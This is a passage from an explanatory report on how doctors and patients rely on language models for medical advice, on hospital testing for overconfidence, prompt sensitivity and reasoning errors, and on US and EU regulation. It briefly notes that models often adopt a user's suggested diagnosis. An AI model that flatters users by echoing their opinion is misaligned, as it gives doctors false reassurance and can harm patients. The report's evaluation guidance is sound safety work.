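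Dermatologists showed a similar reluctance in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which tested diagnostic AI. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologists kept their answer in 487 of these (86%) and gave it up in 82. The AI's advice therefore produced a small net gain of 57 correct answers, which could have been larger if the dermatologists had trusted the AI more when it was right.

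Trials of language models have found benefits of different sizes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reviews two trials of GPT-4. In one, 50 physicians worked on diagnoses, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other, 92 physicians chose treatments and next steps. The model raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

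*Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports a much larger gain in a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, who averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The low score without the model left more room for improvement, and less experienced physicians gained the most. The model alone did better on average than physicians using it, but the physicians beat it in about a third of cases.

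### Physicians who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output too readily. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

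Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases with no inserted error. If the errors affected only the other three, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably even larger.

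The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but it does not show that AI makes them worse overall, because it had no comparison group working without a model. A current model would also rarely make serious errors in half of its cases. But a doctor who sees fewer errors may become less watchful, and a 75-minute session cannot measure that.

Work pressure probably adds to the problem. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that disagreeing with a fluent system takes a lot of mental effort, especially on a busy shift.

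A model's agreement can also mislead a doctor. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany said they felt less uncertain when a model confirmed a diagnosis they had already made. One called this a possible "false sense of security". That agreement is weak evidence if the doctor put the suspected diagnosis in the prompt, because models often adopt a user's opinion. A doctor who leaves it out gets a more independent second opinion.

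### Persuasive explanations

An August 2026 study in *Radiology* examined when readers of medical images accept a model's suggestion. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from either GPT-5 or GPT-4o. GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o received the images and was right in 27%.

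Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. In one case, the model diagnosed a woman's chest mass as a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and gave a convincing explanation. The mass was a different tumour, but four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, a good explanation helped three of five readers who had missed a dangerous fungal infection, and all five named it after reading the model's answer.

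The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A better explanation multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71, and greater reader expertise multiplied them by 0.54. If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, a better explanation would raise that to about 42%, and greater expertise would lower it to about 19%.

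High model confidence was also associated with successful use of the advice (odds ratio 3.82), though the link was weaker among experts. This does not establish that showing higher confidence helps readers, because the confident suggestions may have been right more often, which would make accepting them more successful.

The two setups also differed in both the model and the input, so we cannot attribute the jump from 27% to 76% to the written descriptions alone. A study of brain scans is better evidence that descriptions matter, because the same models received descriptions by different readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports that three models were right 78.8% to 83.8% of the time with neuroradiologists' descriptions. With radiology residents' descriptions, accuracy was as low as roughly 71%. A less experienced reader may therefore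 get worse advice and be less able to recognise it.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared types of explanation. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. The share of GPT-4's diagnoses that radiologists adopted depended on the format:

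| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Adopted when diagnosis and explanation were right | Adopted when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors, but the table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses just as often with the step-by-step explanation as with the short answer.

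Some of the overall gain probably came from GPT-4 giving better answers when it reasoned step by step. A regression that adjusted for those differences still favoured the step-by-step format, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes per format, so the rates for wrong diagnoses depend on a few cases.

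The radiologists also paid little attention to errors in the reasoning. When step-by-step output gave a correct diagnosis, they adopted it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong. Adopting the diagnosis was right in both cases, but a doctor who overlooks a false step may carry it into the patient's record or the next decision.

### People using models at home

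Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors for judging an answer, and they also have to decide what to tell the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people do both in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Between August and October 2024, each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

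When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

Access to a model made little difference to how often people chose the right action, but it made them worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming them were 1.76 times as high.

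The conversations show where information was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models performed worse partly because participants left out facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. The models also misread some messages. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency line, although the participant was in the UK.

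Participants then failed to pick out the useful suggestions. The models generated an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than the models at telling likely conditions from unlikely ones.

Two study participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, to a model in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's answer. Another participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

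The participants were not ill. Real patients might describe their own symptoms better or take more care, but fear and pain could make the task harder. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A higher exam score alone would not show that this problem had been solved, because in some scenarios the models scored above 80% on related MedQA questions while fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer. The later test of ChatGPT Health used prepared cases, so it could not measure what patients leave out or misunderstand.

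### Whether showing uncertainty helps

Lange argues that a system should show its uncertainty so that doctors do not have to doubt every answer themselves. One way to show it is through wording. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 lay people 15 invented chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and fever in a child. Some replies used tentative language and some included a disclaimer.

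Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it worded its replies, and disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether they would seek a second opinion. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each of the five inaccurate replies to be accurate. The 36% was for a reply about a headache with disturbed vision, which can have serious causes.

This is weak evidence about the effect of wording. The researchers did not vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently, and no clinician reviewed their judgments of which replies were accurate. Participants only reported what they thought they would do. Still, the results give no reason to expect that adding "this may be" or "consult a doctor" will prevent overreliance.

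A model's stated confidence gives doctors little help in deciding which predictions to question if it is about the same for right and wrong ones. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a model that predicted which patients with a burst brain artery would later lose blood flow to part of the brain. Its average stated confidence was 74.0% to 74.6% for right predictions and 73.0% to 73.1% for wrong ones. Predictions with at least 75% confidence were right more often than the rest, but about a quarter of them were wrong.

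A signal from other models has shown more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a warning system. As in the 2025 trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The warning system first showed physicians how accurately ChatGPT performed on standard medical tests. It then showed an accuracy rating and a coloured light beside each recommendation, both based on the average judgement of three models from different families. DecenTrialz's listing of the trial gives the example of a red light for low confidence.

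Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is direct evidence that a warning can reduce the damage from wrong advice, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so it cannot show which one helped.

The benefit may be smaller in practice. Other models may find a deliberate error easier to spot than a natural one, because models often share the same gaps and habits. Errors would also be rarer than in the trial, which makes a red light less reliable. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

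| Share of answers that are wrong | Red lights per 100 answers | Red lights that mark a real error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 89% |
| 10% | 17 | 47% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 30% |

The warning system is equally good in every row. But when only one answer in 20 is wrong, seven out of ten red lights are false alarms, and a busy doctor may start to ignore them. In the last row, about one green light in 87 marks a wrong answer and gives the doctor an extra reason to trust it.

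## Testing a medical model for the three failures before and during use

A warning that a model's answer may be wrong is more or less useful depending on how often the model is wrong in the hospital that uses it. The hospital cannot get this error rate from published tests, because they used other patients, other prompts and often older models. It can measure the rate on its own cases, and the same test can check for overconfidence, prompt sensitivity and reasoning hallucinations.

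### Fixing the task and the system

The hospital first writes down who will ask the model, about which patients, and what the people asking will do with the answer. This description needs to be narrow enough to determine which cases belong in the test, such as "Suggest diagnoses and next steps to doctors for adults with chest or abdominal pain" rather than "Answer clinical questions."

The hospital then freezes everything that can change an answer, including the model version, the temperature and reasoning settings, the limit on reply length, the documents that retrieval searches, and the system prompt (hidden instructions that come before every question). The hospital should use a dated version, because a supplier can switch a name like "latest" to a new model. If the hospital runs the model itself, compression also matters. Warner and colleagues found that storing a model's values in 8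 bits did little harm, while 4 bits consistently lowered scores.

The test should cover the whole product, including the screen layout. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leans toward this view in a discussion paper from August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, results for the underlying model alone are unlikely to show that a device built on it works.

Cases should come from the hospital's own records, ideally as a random sample of recent patients. Staff cut each record at the point where a doctor would have asked for help, because later notes may reveal the diagnosis. Two clinicians who have not seen the model's answers then agree on which answers are acceptable, using what later happened to the patient. A random sample may contain no cases of rare, dangerous conditions such as aortic dissection, so the hospital needs a second set of these cases. It should report the results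 on that set separately, because they cannot show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

### How many cases

If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance that n independent cases contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that a clean test leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent cases, no severe errors | The true rate could still be |
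|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital that finds no severe errors in 300 cases can rule out a severe error rate much above 1%, but not a rate of 1%. If its doctors ask the model 20,000 questions a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 severe errors.

A small test can easily miss severe errors. A system with a severe-error rate of 2.9%, the lowest in NOHARM, has a 23% chance of completing 50 cases without a severe error. In 300 cases it would make about nine, a result compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 5.6%.

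Rewording the cases does not make the test larger in this sense. Suppose a hospital writes ten versions of each of 30 cases. If the model misjudges a patient once, it will probably misjudge most versions of that patient. The usual correction divides the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions per case and ρ is the correlation between errors on versions of the same case. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the versions are always all right or all wrong. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 8.2, so the 300 answers are worth about 37 independent cases. If none contains a severe error, the true rate could still be about 8%.

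An overall rate can also hide a weak specialty. Suppose the 300 cases include 50 from each of six specialties, and the model makes 15 serious errors, or 5%. If nine of them are in urology, the rate is 18% there and 2.4% across the other five specialties. The hospital should report each specialty's rate with its number of cases, because small groups also produce false alarms. Even if the true rate were 5% in every specialty, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the six had six or more errors. The hospital should therefore test more cases in a specialty that looks bad before drawing a conclusion.

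### Variants, repeats and confidence

Staff then write four versions of each case that should all get the same answer, much as the specialists did for NOHARM. One version might reorder the findings, another might use a patient's everyday words, a third might use local abbreviations, and the fourth might add an irrelevant normal test result. Two clinicians confirm that the versions are medically equivalent.

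The hospital runs each of the 300 original cases five times and each of their four variants once, for a total of 2,700 runs. It compares the first answer to each original with the answers from the four reruns and the four variants. If 48 of the 1,200 rerun answers differ (4%) and 120 of the 1,200 variant answers differ (10%), wording accounts for about 6 of those 10 percentage points.

Some cases also need a version in which the answer should change. Staff might add a drug allergy, or delete the blood pressure readings so that the correct response is to request them. A model that always repeats its first answer would look stable on the other variants but fail these.

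For each case, the hospital records the model's stated confidence and the agreement between the five identical runs, then scores each measure for calibration and discrimination. It picks a confidence cut-off using half the cases and tests it on the other half. With 30 wrong answers among 300, an AUROC is uncertain by up to about 0.1 in either direction. That is precise enough to tell a useful signal from a useless one, but not to choose between two decent ones.

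A person should also read a sample of the automatic marks, because even GPT-5.1 sometimes didn't follow the requested answer format when Warner and colleagues tested it.

### Checking the steps and grading the harm

Since clinicians cannot read all 2,700 reasoning traces, they could read every trace that led to a severe error, plus 100 chosen at random from the first runs with right answers, where an invented finding is easiest to miss. They would check each step against the record and the guidelines and note any missing steps, such as a warning against blood thinners. If eight of the 100 traces contain a false step, the true share of such traces among all right answers is probably between 3.5% and 15%. Some products display only a summary of the trace, so the hospital can check only that.

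Grading errors by severity needs as much care as finding them. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 72% of 572 wrong answers to radiology questions as moderately or highly severe. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.02), so the 72% is unreliable. Before grading begins, a hospital should define each severity level by what would happen if a doctor followed the answer exactly, and give examples. Two clinicians should then grade every error independently, and the hospital should report their agreement.

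A language model can help with the grading, but it needs checking too. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a study in which each model graded consistently, but different models hardly agreed on absolute scores (0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their own panel of five included the model that wrote the answers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a stricter standard, under which graders, including language models, would be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer.

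### Which safeguards fail together

Each safeguard addresses some errors and misses others:

| Safeguard | Mainly addresses | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence cut-off set on local cases | Overconfidence | Wrong answers given as confidently as right ones |
| Several runs or rewordings, with disagreements sent to a doctor | Prompt sensitivity | The same wrong answer every time |
| Fixed form for entering a case | Prompt sensitivity and missing facts | Facts that someone enters wrongly |
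| Checking steps against the record and guidelines | Reasoning hallucination | Steps that the trace leaves out |
| Retrieval | Gaps in medical knowledge | Misread cases and passages about the wrong disease |
| Second model from another company | Mistakes specific to one model | Mistakes that both models make |

Combining two safeguards helps less if they miss the same errors. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and a first check misses 10 of them. If a second check misses 20% of errors independently of the first, only two of those 10 get through. If the second check usually misses the same errors as the first, perhaps seven do. A hospital can measure this by running both checks on the errors from its own test and counting those that neither catches.

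Models that read the same passages are especially likely to share an error. Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 169 radiology questions to 34 models, first without help and then with the same evidence report, which software had compiled from a radiology reference. Average accuracy rose from 74% to 81% with the report. Agreement on the right answer rose for 95 questions, but agreement on a wrong answer rose for 11. A vote among such models therefore partly reflects their shared source rather than independent opinions. Having a second model answer before it sees the retrieved passages would keep the two opinions more independent.

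Testing a model with repeated prompts overlaps heavily with testing it with reworded ones, so a hospital that already uses one method would probably gain more from checking the model's reasoning steps against the patient's record than from adding the other.

### Testing again after a change

A result applies only to the system the hospital tested. In tests by Omar and colleagues, a one-line caution in the prompt reduced errors, so deleting such a line from a system prompt could increase them. A new model version can also change how often the model guesses and how often it is right when it states 90% confidence, so the old confidence cut-off may no longer work.

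After any change, the hospital reruns the same cases and compares the old and new answers case by case. Suppose the old version got 30 of 300 cases wrong and the new one gets 38 wrong, with 12 answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the update were equally likely to break an answer as to fix one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so there is some doubt that the new version is worse overall. Clinicians should still read the 12 new errors, because a single dangerous one may be reason enough to keep the old version.

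Suppliers can also change a model without notice. Innolitics, a consultancy that develops medical software, has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch this. If the model otherwise gives the same answers every time, a 50-case test would almost certainly detect an update that changes 10% of answers. It would miss about a third of updates that change only 2%, so a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes is still worthwhile.

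The hospital should keep its test cases private and replace some of them regularly. If staff adjust the system prompt until the system passes the same 300 cases, its score will overstate how well it handles new patients.

### Monitoring in use

Before doctors see any answers, the hospital can run the system on current patients and record its output without using it in their care. This reveals problems that are missing from tidy test cases, such as half-finished notes. A supervised trial can then measure what doctors do with the advice.

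Once the system is in use, clinicians should review a random sample of its answers, but a small sample will be slow to show a rise in errors. Suppose they review 100 answers a month and the rate of severe errors doubles from 1% to 2%. The chance of finding at least one in a month rises only from 63% to 87%, so one month's review provides very little evidence of the change. Over a year, the expected number found rises from 12 to 24, which is clearer evidence but takes much longer to collect.

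Other signals are faster, although they do not count errors directly:

- the share of answers above the confidence cut-off
- how often the model asks for more information
- the flip rate on a daily sample of questions that software reruns and rewords
- how often doctors reject the advice, by specialty

A sudden shift in any of these is a reason to repeat the full test. The cause may be the model, a new template for patient notes or the start of the flu season. If doctors start rejecting fewer answers, the answers may have improved or the doctors may have become less careful. Training cases with a planted error can help distinguish the two. Staff should also have an easy way to report mistakes, though the reports will leave out errors that nobody noticed.

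The hospital should decide in advance which results will make it restrict the system or switch it off, and who has the authority to do so.

### What US regulators require

A 2016 US law excludes software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

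The fourth condition matters most for language models. The FDA considers a doctor making a time-critical decision unlikely to have time for such a review. A tool meant for cases like the man with chest pain would therefore probably count as a device, while one that helps plan treatment for a chronic illness might not. An official confirmed at a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a tool built on a language model may meet the condition if it gives professionals enough to review.

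The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing their data, methods and validation results in plain language, and by having the software point out missing or unexpected inputs. The guidance is not binding, and it does not list a calibration test, reworded cases or a check of reasoning steps. A doctor's review is also a weak safeguard when a language model writes the explanation, because doctors can overlook errors in the explanation, and it may not show what produced the answer.

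The August discussion paper comes closer to addressing the three failures. According to Innolitics' summary, it proposes ten areas for testing. One covers calibration and counts false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Another covers repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. A third covers diagnoses that the model settles on too early, but no area is devoted to whether each reasoning step is true. An advisory committee had recommended that makers report hallucination rates, uncertainty and the severity of errors, according to an FDA summary.

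None of this is a requirement yet. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA's page on the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Covington, says formal policy could be months or years away.

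The FDA also has little precedent for authorising devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices but found none that appeared to use it. Innolitics identifies one exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, while a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions, which may explain why the two sources differ.

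The regulatory status of general-purpose chatbots is unclear. The January guidance treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Covington notes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that consumer tools were spreading while no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The discussion paper's proposed risk scale would still rate advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high-risk, and Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

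There is also disagreement about who should do the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Makers have access to details that hospitals lack, but only the hospital can provide its own patients, notes and working conditions for testing.

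### What European rules require

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs assessment by an outside body before sale. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in such devices as high-risk. It requires makers to achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, state the accuracy measures in the instructions, and design their systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use high-risk systems must follow the instructions and monitor their performance.

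A maker could use calibration scores and results on reworded cases as evidence of accuracy and robustness, but the Act mentions neither, and it does not require anyone to check reasoning steps. The Act's accuracy and robustness duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, and separately proposed that they no longer apply directly to medical devices. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier which duties currently apply.

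In Europe, the maker's stated purpose determines whether a chatbot is a medical device, so a general-purpose chatbot does not become one merely because people ask it about their health. The AI Act has separate rules for the models behind such chatbots. These rules cover matters like technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks, but they do not require medical testing. A hospital that uses its own system prompt to turn a general model into a diagnostic tool may take on some of the maker's legal duties.
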